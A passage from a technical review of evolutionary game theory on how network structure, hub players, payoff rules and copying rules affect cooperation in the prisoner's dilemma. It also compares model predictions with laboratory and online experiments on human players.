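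The bottom row agrees with the simulated T_c for pairwise comparison, which also approaches 1 as noise becomes very large. Self-play raises this limit. If each player also plays against itself but still compares itself only with its neighbours, Allen and Nowak's formula for the stricter test gives T < (k + 2)/k in a large population, or T < 1.5 with four neighbours. In the donation game, the benefit must exceed k + 1 times the cost, so that a cooperator's average benefit from helping itself is greater than the cost.

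The formulas for the stricter test are exact at weak selection on any network that looks the same from every player's position, including lattices with triangles. The formulas for beating 1/N with the simplified payoffs are less reliable because they depend on pair approximation.

Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, tested similar pair-approximation formulas with other payoffs. They introduced 100 players with a new strategy into a population of 10,000 and checked whether that number had grown after five rounds. The formulas worked well on random regular graphs. On lattices, they became less accurate as the shortest loops got shorter. They were very accurate with three neighbours, where the shortest loop has six players, and fairly accurate with four. They failed with six neighbours, where the lattice has triangles.

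### Taking over is not the same as surviving

Even at weak selection, cooperators and defectors can coexist for a long time in a large population, so a temptation of 1.92 under death-birth updating is not the value above which cooperators die out. Ohtsuki and Nowak's replicator equation gives the proportion of each when they coexist.

In this equation, a regular network has the same effect as changing the payoffs in a well-mixed population. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, lists the changes for each kind of updating. For death-birth updating and the simplified payoffs, the network adds

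h = (k + 1 − T)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

to what a cooperator gets from a defector, and subtracts the same amount from what the defector gets. Cooperators and defectors then do equally well when the share of cooperators is h/(T − 1). If cooperators are rarer than this, they become more common, and if they are more common, they become rarer. With four neighbours, the share is

(5 − T)/[10(T − 1)].

| Temptation, k = 4 | Stable share of cooperators | What changes at this temptation |
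|---|---|---|
| 15/11, about 1.36 | 100% | defectors can first persist |
| 35/23, about 1.52 | 67% | a lone defector's chance of taking over rises above 1/N |
| 5/3, about 1.67 | 50% | defectors become likelier than cooperators to take over |
| 25/13, about 1.92 | 33% | a lone cooperator's chance falls below 1/N |
| 5 | 0% | cooperators can no longer persist |

The limit of 1.92 is therefore the temptation at which the stable share of cooperators falls to one third. Between 1.52 and 1.92, a lone cooperator and a lone defector each have a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of the other type. This is possible because selection favours whichever type is rare.

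The donation game has no stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, because its payoffs add up so that the same type has the advantage at every share of cooperators. Defectors have it when b/c is below k, and cooperators when b/c is above k. This makes the rule look like a critical value for survival, but the match between advantage and survival does not extend to other payoffs.

Whether the mixture lasts depends on population size as well as noise. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that their equation is a good approximation when the number of players times the strength of selection is much greater than 1. In the simulations of the b/c rule with 100 players, this product was 1, so one strategy soon took over by chance.

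The rules for weak selection also predict survival poorly when payoffs strongly influence copying. Under pairwise comparison, they give a limit of T = 1 on every regular network, but the simulated T_c at lower noise differs between networks and can be well above 1. These differences arise from clusters that can grow or hold only because players usually copy better earners, and this effect disappears when copying is almost random.

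### Tracing strategies back in time

Coalescent theory extends the exact results for weak selection to networks of any shape. Benjamin Allen and colleagues published the general method in 2017. It traces each player's strategy back to the neighbour it was copied from, then to the neighbour that player had copied, and so on back in time. When payoffs do not influence copying, this path is a random walk on the network.

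Tracing two players' strategies back far enough leads to a common source. The average time back to that source is their coalescence time. Players with a short coalescence time probably share a strategy, because there has been little time for their strategies to diverge. Coalescence times therefore contain the information about clustering that pair approximation estimates with q.

*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, describes the calculation in three steps:

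1. For the chosen copying rule and starting arrangement, write the condition under which a small effect of payoffs raises the cooperators' chance of taking over. Under pairwise comparison, this condition depends on the payoff differences between neighbours with different strategies.
2. Insert the payoffs of the game, which shows whose coalescence times the calculation needs.
3. Solve the equations for these times on the network in question, and put the results back into the condition.

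For the donation game, the second step needs only the coalescence times of pairs. With the simplified payoffs, calculating whether a lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N requires coalescence times for groups of three, unless the network's symmetry simplifies the problem. This is because what a player earns from a neighbour depends on both of their strategies, and comparing that with another player's payoff brings in a third strategy.

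The method can also handle links of different strengths. When every player is in an equivalent position and each player's link weights add up to 1, Allen and Nowak show that k in the b/c rule becomes one divided by the sum of the squares of a player's link weights. For example, if each player has four neighbours but 70 per cent of its interactions are with one of them and 10 per cent with each of the others, the benefit needs to be only about 1.9 times the cost, instead of four times. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, define a similar "effective degree" for all networks in which every player has the same total link weight.

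On an irregular network, the third step can require a very large calculation. For N players, the equations for pairs involve a matrix with N² rows and N² columns, or a million of each for 1,000 players. Most entries are zero, but Wang and colleagues say that a laptop runs out of memory at about this size. The largest population they found in the literature had about 5,000 players, while a laptop can easily simulate 160,000. Exact calculations for stronger selection are even harder, because the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the population. They are feasible only for special networks, such as a star with one central player.

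## What changes when some players have many more neighbours than others?

Most of the results so far come from networks on which all players have the same number of neighbours. In a scale-free network, the share of players with k neighbours falls as a power of k, so most players have only a few neighbours and a small number, called hubs, have very many. On such networks, cooperators can be in the majority at temptations that would wipe them out on a four-neighbour lattice. This advantage depends on several assumptions, above all that a player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from games with each neighbour.

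Researchers usually build scale-free networks with a method from the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert. Players join one at a time, and each links to, say, two existing players, chosen with probability proportional to their degree. The average degree is then 4, but about half of the players have only two neighbours and about 1.4 per cent have 20 or more. Early players become the hubs, and many of them link to one another. In an Erdős–Rényi random network with the same number of links, each link joins two players picked at random. Degrees vary only moderately around 4, and a player with 20 neighbours practically never occurs.

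Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the game on Barabási–Albert networks in 2005. Their players used a rule often called proportional imitation. Each player adds up its payoffs from all its neighbours, draws one neighbour at random and copies it only if it earned more, with probability

(neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / (T × the larger of the two degrees).

Devlin and Treloar (2009), in *A network criterion for the success of cooperation*, summarise evidence that cooperators can be in the majority on some scale-free networks over the whole range of temptations in the dilemma. The copying rule alone does not explain this. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, used the same rule on lattices and random regular graphs with four, six and eight neighbours, and found that these networks made very little difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

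In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) repeated the simulations with 10,000 players and varied both T and S. The results were the same for populations of 100 to 100,000. With S = 0, cooperators outnumbered defectors on Barabási–Albert networks at every T up to 2, the highest value tested. A negative S harmed cooperators much more than a high T did.

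### Two hubs, one of them a defector

A defecting hub earns a lot too. Santos and colleagues point out that if a cooperator with N₁ neighbours and a defector with N₂ each have D defecting neighbours, the cooperator earns N₁ − D and the defector earns T(N₂ − D). The player with more links may therefore earn more, whatever its strategy. Cooperators gain the advantage only over several rounds, as neighbours start to copy the hubs.

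Suppose that T = 1.5 and two linked hubs, A and B, each have 20 small neighbours with no other links. A cooperates, B defects, and half of each hub's small neighbours cooperate at the start. A earns 10, one from each cooperating neighbour. B earns 16.5, because it exploits ten small neighbours and A.

1. B's cooperating neighbours earn nothing. Each copies B with probability 16.5/(1.5 × 21), or 52 per cent. B loses 1.5 for every neighbour it converts.
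2. A's defecting neighbours earn 1.5 each by exploiting A. Each copies A with probability 8.5/31.5, or 27 per cent. A gains 1 for every neighbour it converts, which makes the next conversion likelier.
3. A is ahead after a single round, as the averages in the table show.

| Round | A's cooperating small neighbours | A earns | B's cooperating small neighbours | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16.5 |
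| After 1 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| After 2 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| After 4 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

At the start B earns more than A, so there is a small risk that A will copy B. A draws B once in 21 rounds and would then copy it with a probability of 21 per cent. After four rounds A is no longer at risk of copying B, and B copies A in 44 per cent of the rounds in which it draws A.

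B may still have trouble rebuilding its neighbourhood. By the time it switches to cooperation, it has probably lost its last cooperating small neighbours. It then earns only 1, from A, while each of its small neighbours earns 1.5 from exploiting it, so none of them will copy it. B needs at least one more cooperating neighbour before the others will copy it. In a full Barabási–Albert network, every newcomer links to two players, often both hubs, so some of B's small neighbours are probably also A's.

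Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2007), in *Robustness of cooperation in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma on complex networks*, describe this as a positive feedback that works only for cooperating hubs. They add that dividing by the larger degree slows all copying to and from hubs whose payoffs are small compared with their degree.

### One core or several

The share of cooperators can stay steady while many players keep switching between cooperation and defection. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007) therefore followed individual players. They used networks of 4,000 players with an average degree of 4 and the same copying rule, let each population settle for at least 5,000 rounds, and then watched it for 10,000 more. Some players cooperated throughout, some defected throughout, and the rest kept switching.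 Over a wide range of temptations, the switchers were the largest group.

On the scale-free networks, the permanent cooperators formed a single connected core at every temptation where any existed. The core contained the hubs, which joined groups of cooperators that would otherwise have been separate. On random networks, the permanent cooperators formed a single core only when the temptation T was close to 1, and several cores at higher temptations. Permanent defectors on scale-free networks stayed in scattered groups until they had taken over the whole network.

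The last cores also disappear differently on the two kinds of network. On random networks, the chance of finding any core drops suddenly to zero at T = 2. Poncela and colleagues observed that the few permanent cooperators left there at high temptations form closed rings, which fits the sudden drop. Under proportional imitation, as at zero noise, no player copies a lower earner, so a ring is safe until T reaches 2 if each defector beside it touches only one member. On scale-free networks, cores disappear gradually, and some still exist above T = 2, outside the usual prisoner's dilemma.

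Poncela and colleagues varied the initial share of cooperators from 10 to 80 per cent and always found a single core on Barabási–Albert networks. Above T = 1.7, the core's size hardly depended on the initial share. The overall level of cooperation still rose with the initial share, because the switching players spent more time cooperating or fewer players defected permanently.

### How defectors strip the core

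A core lasts as long as no member can be tempted away. If a member touches k_c cooperators, it earns k_c, and a defector beside it earns more only if that defector touches more than

k_c/T

cooperators. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues use this as the condition for a stable core.

Under this condition, hubs are much safer than cluster members with few neighbours. At T = 1.5, a member with two cooperating neighbours is at risk from a neighbouring defector that touches at least two cooperators, but a hub with 30 cooperating neighbours is at risk only if a neighbouring defector touches at least 21. At T = 2.1, these thresholds fall to one and 15. Edge members with few neighbours therefore start defecting first. This leaves the members behind them with fewer cooperating neighbours (a lower k_c), so they become the new edge, and cooperation shrinks layer by layer towards the hubs.

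Above T = 1.7, Poncela and colleagues could describe the core by a threshold degree that depends on T. Almost all players with more neighbours than this threshold cooperated permanently, and almost none with fewer did. Cooperation declined faster on random networks, since a core split into several pieces has more members in contact with players who switch strategies.

### More triangles, earlier collapse

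Barabási–Albert networks contain few triangles for their size, whereas people's friends are often friends with each other. Assenza, Gómez-Gardenes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, varied the number of triangles without changing the distribution of degrees. They grew networks of 5,000 players in which each newcomer made three links. After the first link, each further link went with probability p to a neighbour of the player the newcomer had just joined, which closed a triangle.

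With the most triangles, nearly everyone cooperated up to T = 2. Without extra triangles, cooperation declined steadily over the same range. But the networks with many triangles then lost almost all their cooperators between T = 2 and T = 2.5, and the others kept a few for longer:

| Clustering coefficient | Temptation at which 5 per cent still cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.7 |
| 0.33 | 2.6 |
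| 0.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 2.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, triangles increase cooperation but also lower the temptation at which it nearly disappears. Assenza and colleagues attribute the increase to players with few neighbours who are linked both to a hub and to each other. Because these players also earn something from each other, they do not immediately defect when the hub does. The collapse is sharper because defection no longer spreads upward from less connected players to hubs. Once it starts to spread, it reaches players of every degree, and there is no degree above which all players are safe from it.

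In networks with few triangles, players with a middling number of neighbours cooperated least. Many of the players with the fewest neighbours were linked only to hubs and adopted the hubs' strategy.

Cooperators may also form groups that are not visible in a drawing of the network. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2018) treats many triangles in a network as a sign that players have positions in an underlying space, and finds that cooperators survive in clusters of players close together in that space.

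### Links between hubs

The Barabási–Albert model gives some players many links and also tends to link those players to one another. To separate the two effects, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, shuffled the links while keeping each player's degree the same. Cooperation fell, but it still survived at higher temptations than on random networks. The permanent cooperators no longer always formed a single core, and there were fewer of them than on the original scale-free networks or the random ones. Between T = 1.2 and T = 1.9, most players kept switching between cooperation and defection.

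A simple calculation shows why degree still matters after the shuffling. If every player's neighbours are equally likely to cooperate, a cooperator with k′ neighbours earns more than a defector with k neighbours when

k′ > Tk.

At T = 1.5, a cooperator needs at least seven neighbours to convert a defector with four. Poncela and colleagues built equations on this basis for each number of neighbours. The equations worked when all the best-connected players cooperated at the start, but failed for random starts, in which players with the same number of neighbours can have very different surroundings.

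Devlin and Treloar give a formula for shuffled networks. If V is the average degree and N is the average degree of a player's neighbours, half of the population should cooperate at about

T = 1 + (N − V)/N.

The average degree of a player's neighbours, N, exceeds the average degree of all players, V, whenever degrees differ, because a player with many links is a neighbour to many others. In one of the paper's networks, V was 6 and N was 13.35, which gives a critical temptation of T = 1.55. A random network with an average degree of 4 has N = 5 and T = 1.2. If all degrees are equal, the formula gives T = 1, and cooperators did vanish almost immediately in the paper's simulations of random regular graphs.

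The formula agreed well with simulations of 10,000 players, especially for average degrees of 6 and 8, but its derivation is less convincing. It compares a cooperator of degree N with a defector of degree V, and subtracts from the cooperator's payoff the gains it forgoes by not defecting. Players who copy others based on payoff do not consider those gains. Comparing only the payoffs would put the threshold above 2 in the first example.

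Unequal degrees also stop helping cooperation when players have many neighbours on average. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found that cooperation could not evolve on such networks unless players could change their links.

### What if payoffs are averaged?

All of these results use payoffs summed over neighbours. If a player's payoff is instead its average per neighbour, no cooperator can earn more than 1. In the example of the two hubs, each small defector beside A has an average of 1.5, so A can never convert any of them. B still reduces its own payoff, but A's payoff no longer grows.

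Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, show that averaging payoffs changes the game. Consider the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 on a star, where one hub is linked to ten other players. A neighbour that helps the hub loses 1 but raises the hub's average payoff by only 0.3. When the hub helps a neighbour, the hub's average falls by only 0.1 and the neighbour gains 3. The hub therefore loses little by cooperating, while a neighbour that cooperates loses more than the hub gains. They also prove that when copying is very noisy on a large star, averaging completely removes the network's ability to favour cooperation.

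When all players have the same number of neighbours, averaging a player's payoffs instead of summing them only weakens the effect of payoffs on copying, so earlier work on lattices could use either method.

In *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (2017), Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama compared summed and averaged payoffs on Barabási–Albert networks with 1,000 players and an average degree of 4. They used pairwise comparison at K = 10, with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. They calculated that cooperation should tend to grow once cooperators made up more than 40 per cent of players if payoffs were summed, or 92 per cent if they were averaged.

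These tipping points are approximate because they don't account for which players cooperate. With summed payoffs, 93 of 500 runs that started with 20 per cent cooperators ended with everyone cooperating, although 20 per cent is well below the tipping point. Cooperators presumably occupied the important hubs in those runs.

### Costs for each link

Charging players for every link weakens hubs in a similar way. Ichinose and colleagues cite earlier work by Naoki Masuda showing that these participation costs cancel the advantage of unequal networks. The charge makes no difference on a regular network, where everyone pays the same amount, but on an unequal network a hub pays far more than a player with one link. In the example, if each link costs h, A starts with 10 − 21h and a small defector beside it has 1.5 − h, so A can recruit only if h is below 0.425.

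Setting P = 0 can also affect the outcome when players have different numbers of neighbours. Roca and colleagues note that adding the same positive amount to all four payoffs favours well-connected players, while adding a negative amount harms them.

How well cooperators do also depends on whether their total cost grows with their number of neighbours. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compares the usual donation game, where it does, with a version in which each cooperator divides one fixed cost among its neighbours. Cooperators could dominate on scale-free networks in both versions, but they did much better with the fixed cost, because a cooperating hub then has the same total cost as any other cooperator.

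A hub's payoff also depends on how often it can play. Maciejewski and colleagues simulated players who met one neighbour at a time and accumulated payoffs until they next copied someone. Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices when there were few interactions between updates. With many interactions, cooperation on lattices rose to almost the same level, because some players happened to interact more often, accumulated more and therefore copied others less, which gave them still more time to accumulate payoffs.

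### Random changes of strategy

A hub that switches to defection by accident puts cooperation among all its neighbours at risk. Ichinose and colleagues tested this by giving each player a 1 per cent chance of reversing its strategy after every update. Barabási–Albert populations with summed payoffs ended up all cooperating or all defecting without these random changes, but with them reached a mixture of about 48 per cent cooperators from every starting share of cooperators.

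Ichinose and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable to random changes. Cooperation also fell on the other networks they tested, from 58 to 41 per cent on random regular graphs and from 55 to 28 per cent on the square lattice. The comparison is not entirely fair, because these two networks had a temptation of only 1.005 and much less noise in the copying. The 48 per cent on scale-free networks also overstates how well cooperation survives there, because random changes alone would push any population towards 50 per cent. They attribute most of the final mixture of cooperators and defectors to these changes.

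### Different copying rules

Roca and colleagues argue that population structure has no general effect on cooperation, because the outcome depends on the game and the copying rule. On scale-free networks, it can also depend on the timing of updates. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) tested a rule that mixes best-neighbour imitation with a more random kind of copying. Whether players updated together or one at a time made little difference on lattices, but sometimes made a very large difference on scale-free networks. They had no explanation for this.

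More recent simulations suggest that the choice of update rule matters most when hubs have many links. Pereda and Muller (2026), in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, compared proportional imitation with pairwise comparison at K = 0.1 on networks of 1,000 players. Both rules produced the same overall pattern, but their results differed most on Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of 16.

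One model adds social pressure to the game, so that defectors gain less from exploiting a cooperator who is surrounded by vigilant players. On random networks with an average degree of 4, counting neighbours of neighbours as well as direct neighbours raised the critical temptation by about 36 per cent. On dense Barabási–Albert networks, a small change in how quickly the pressure faded with distance could turn weak cooperation into strong cooperation.

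Hubs can matter even when strategies spread by migration. In *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026), each node holds a whole population, and cooperators and defectors move between nodes at different rates. On a scale-free network, the best-connected fifth of the nodes differed sharply from the rest, whereas on a random network with an average degree of 10, the differences between nodes grew only gradually with degree.

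### What survives the objections?

Unequal degrees favour cooperation when payoffs are summed over neighbours, each link takes little from a player's payoff, the average degree is low and players rarely change strategy at random, but not in general. Links between hubs strengthen the effect, but Poncela and colleagues shuffled the networks and found that some of it remains without those links.

The special role of cooperating hubs holds under several copying rules. Vilone, Capraro and Ramasco (2018), in *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks*, started with cooperators only on nodes of a chosen degree and defectors everywhere else. When a defector became a cooperator, it copied a player with more neighbours than itself in about 98 per cent of cases under best-neighbour imitation and 69 per cent under proportional imitation. Cooperation also spread from better-connected to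 less-connected players under a rule based on experiments with people. Invasions succeeded only if the first cooperators were well connected and numerous, and if degrees were very unequal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, calculated that even when copying is almost random, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population if it has more neighbours. Whether hubs help cooperation among people is less certain, and Vilone and colleagues note that recent experiments cast doubt on the benefits of network structure in human groups.

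## Do people on networks behave as the models predict?

In most experiments, people with fixed neighbours cooperated about as much as people whose neighbours changed every round. The main exception is a set of games on rings, where cooperating brought a large benefit to a few neighbours. The experiments also tested whether people copy better earners, as nearly all the models assume.

### Fixed neighbours, falling cooperation

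Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 biology students into groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing. In 15 groups, players kept the same four neighbours for 25 rounds. In the other 10, everyone moved to a new random position each round. About 70 per cent cooperated in the first round in both kinds of group. Cooperation then fell, with no significant difference between them, and no stable clusters formed.

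Clusters are hard to observe in such small groups. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) therefore placed 169 students on a single 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, as in Nowak and May's model. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with changing neighbours, and 58 in new fixed positions.

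*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest experiment, which used payoffs in the same proportions. Of the 1,229 secondary-school students who took part, 625 played on a four-neighbour lattice and 604 on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others. They played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with changing ones.

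With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, the results with fixed neighbours were:

| Experiment | Network | T | S | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 × 4 lattice, k = 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 70% at first, 27% on average |
| Grujić and colleagues | 13 × 13 lattice, k = 8 | 1.43 | 0 | above 50%, falling to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 25 × 25 lattice, k = 4 | 1.43 | 0 | about 60%, falling to about 30% |
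| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | unequal degrees, k = 2 to 16 | 1.43 | 0 | about 60%, falling to about 30% |

In the two larger experiments, cooperation was low from the start when neighbours changed every round. But the same people had just watched cooperation decline with fixed neighbours, so the low start doesn't show that fixed neighbours had helped. When Grujić and colleagues fixed the neighbours again, cooperation restarted at only 32 per cent and fell to its previous level. Traulsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups for fixed and changing neighbours.

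Best-neighbour imitation predicts far more cooperation on the eight-neighbour lattice than people showed in the experiment. Segovia-Martín's simulations ended with 88 per cent cooperators at T = 1.45, which lies between the same two thresholds as the experimental temptation of 1.43. Grujić and colleagues found that on a 13 × 13 lattice this rule leads to either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, depending on the starting conditions.

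The pairwise comparison rule predicts that cooperators die out. At low noise they vanish at a temptation of about T = 1.2 on the eight-neighbour lattice, and on the four-neighbour lattice they never survive above T = 1.078, whatever the noise. The rule does not explain why people kept cooperating in a fifth to a third of their choices, whether or not their neighbours stayed the same.

### Rings on which cooperation lasted

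Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experiments used payoffs for which theory predicts that cooperation will fail. They tested the rule that b/c must exceed k, which comes from the theory of very noisy copying. They arranged players on rings for a donation game in which each player could give up 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60.

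In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when positions changed every round. The difference in the second half was statistically significant (P = 0.039), though there were only 13 sessions.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online, who played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. It combined benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours (k). In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game, while in the other six it kept falling. The odds that a player cooperated in the last round were about twice as high in those three combinations as in the other six, and still about 1.6 times as high after Rand and colleagues allowed for the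 effect of b/c itself. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) took 45 to 60 per cent as the level of cooperation to expect from these results.

Rand and colleagues measured clustering as the fraction of a cooperator's neighbours who cooperate minus the same fraction for a defector. This difference averaged 0.14 when b/c exceeded k and about zero otherwise. In the donation game, cooperators and defectors earn the same when the difference equals c/b, which is 0.17 when b/c is 6 and 0.25 when b/c is 4. Clustering therefore closed much of the earnings gap but probably not all of it. Cooperators still earned about 7 points less per round, though this gap was not statistically significant.

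The copying rule could matter at the edge of a cluster. When each player has two neighbours and b/c = 6, a cooperator inside a cluster earns 100 points, one at the edge earns 40, the defector beside it earns 60 and the next defector earns nothing. If players copy a neighbour with probability proportional to that neighbour's earnings, the edge cooperator will usually keep cooperating, because its neighbours earn 100 and 60. The defector beside it will switch, because its neighbours earn 40 and 0. Under pairwise comparison, the edge cooperator may instead compare its own 40 points with the defector's 60.

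Rand and colleagues suggest another explanation, which doesn't depend on people copying each other. When b/c exceeds k, a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour does better than it would if everyone defected. People who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it might therefore keep cooperating.

### Did the earlier experiments meet the condition?

For payoffs that do not fit the donation game, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with

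(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S).

This gives 3 for the payoffs Traulsen and colleagues used, which is less than the four neighbours each player had, and 5.67 for those Grujić and colleagues used, which is less than their players' eight. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' payoffs also give 5.67, but their players had only four neighbours on the lattice and an average of 3.13 on the other network. Their experiment therefore met the condition, but cooperation still fell.

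Grujić and Lenaerts tested the rule again with 144 players, who played 50 rounds in groups of 16, each group on a 4 × 4 lattice. The payoffs were T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, which give a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They concluded that the rule may need revision.

Group size is a simpler explanation. The rule that b/c must exceed k applies to large populations, and Allen and Nowak's exact condition is stricter for small ones. With 16 players who each have four neighbours, b/c must exceed 7 rather than 4.

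| Experiment | k | Ratio in the experiment | Ratio needed at this group size | Did cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | 7 | no |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | no |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | yes, three treatments pooled |
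| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | yes, three treatments pooled |

The corrected rule fits every row except the large lattice. It also does better than the break-even explanation, which predicts lasting cooperation in Grujić and Lenaerts' groups because a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned 5 points there, compared with 4 if everyone defected.

Rand and colleagues note that the large experiment ran only once on each network, and that teenagers may have experimented more than older players. Such experimenting raises the required ratio. If a player surrounded by its own type switches with probability s, and u = 2s, the condition for a large branching network becomes

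b/c > 2k(1 − u) / [k − √(k² − 4(k − 1)(1 − u)²)].

With four neighbours, the required ratio rises from 4 without random switching to 5.7 at a switching rate of about 10 per cent. This increase would be enough to explain why cooperation declined on the large lattice.

Measured rates of switching strategy vary widely. Traulsen and colleagues found that cooperators with four cooperating neighbours defected in the next round 28 per cent of the time, though they observed only 45 such cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. In Rand and colleagues' online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1 per cent of the time when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was at most the number of neighbours k, but only 5.1 per cent when it was higher. If each member of a 3 × 3 block of cooperators defected independently at the 28 per cent rate,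 all nine would still be cooperating after one round only 5 per cent of the time. At the 5.1 per cent rate, they would be 62 per cent of the time.

These changes may not be random. A player surrounded by cooperators can earn the highest possible payoff by defecting. Rand and colleagues also suggest that people explore more when they correctly judge the game to be unfavourable to cooperation. If so, frequent switching is partly a result of those unfavourable payoffs rather than a separate cause of cooperation's failure. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, read Traulsen and colleagues' results more narrowly, as evidence that exploration prevents cooperation within the time an experiment can last.

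*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (2025) repeated the comparison with language models as players, on networks with two, four and six neighbours per player. The fixed networks did not stabilize cooperation.

### Do people copy better earners?

In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, 62 per cent of choices at the start matched best-neighbour imitation. The remaining share, initially 38 per cent, shrank by about 4 per cent per round, which implies that it was about 16 per cent by the end. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites 38 per cent as an upper limit on the share of changes that imitation leaves unexplained.

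A player's choice can match the best neighbour's without imitation. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found that the highest earner in a neighbourhood was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying the best neighbour. About 75 per cent of choices matched, only slightly more than when the researchers shuffled the players' positions, although the difference was statistically significant. In the 13 × 13 experiment, the match was no better than chance, and no player reported copying the best neighbour.

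Grujić and Lenaerts tested imitation more directly by showing neighbours' earnings to 80 of their players and hiding them from the other 64. Players who saw the earnings were more likely to change their action when a neighbour had earned much more, and the effect grew with the difference. Overall cooperation was similar in both treatments. So people do respond to earnings, but Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that the response could also be emotional.

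Players responded weakly to differences in earnings. Traulsen and colleagues fitted a version of the pairwise comparison formula in which each player looks at the best earner using the other strategy. The fit gives K = 0.83, almost certainly in euros. If the unit were 10 cents, a cooperator who saw a defector earn 40 cents more would switch 99 per cent of the time, and cooperation would have collapsed almost at once.

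Two cooperators earned only 20 cents more each than two defectors. The models usually set this difference to 1, and on that scale the noise, K, is about 4. The effect of earnings in Grujić and Lenaerts' data implies almost the same value, 3.9. Wang, Perc and colleagues seem to have used the original value, 0.83, without rescaling it, which would make their noise about five times too low.

At a noise level of K = 4, a player copies a neighbour who earns 1 more in 56 per cent of comparisons. On the square lattice, the critical temptation has already fallen to 1.03 at K = 1.15, so pairwise comparison at K = 4 predicts no lasting clusters at the temptations used in the experiments. A realistic model would also need players to switch strategy spontaneously, at rates between about 5 and 28 per cent depending on the payoffs.

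### Responding to cooperation

Many players seemed to respond to what their neighbours did instead of what they earned. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely to when more neighbours had cooperated. In the last part of the experiment, 91 of the 169 players followed this pattern, 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated.

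Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks and found no response to neighbours' payoffs. These players saw the payoffs, so missing information cannot explain why the result differs from Grujić and Lenaerts'.

Under this behaviour, a cluster's high earnings do little to keep the players at its edge cooperating. On the 13 × 13 lattice, players who had cooperated were more than 50 per cent likely to continue if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. A player at the corner of a 3 × 3 block of cooperators has exactly three such neighbours, so it has only a slightly better than even chance of continuing. Defectors outside the block rarely start cooperating, however much its members earn.

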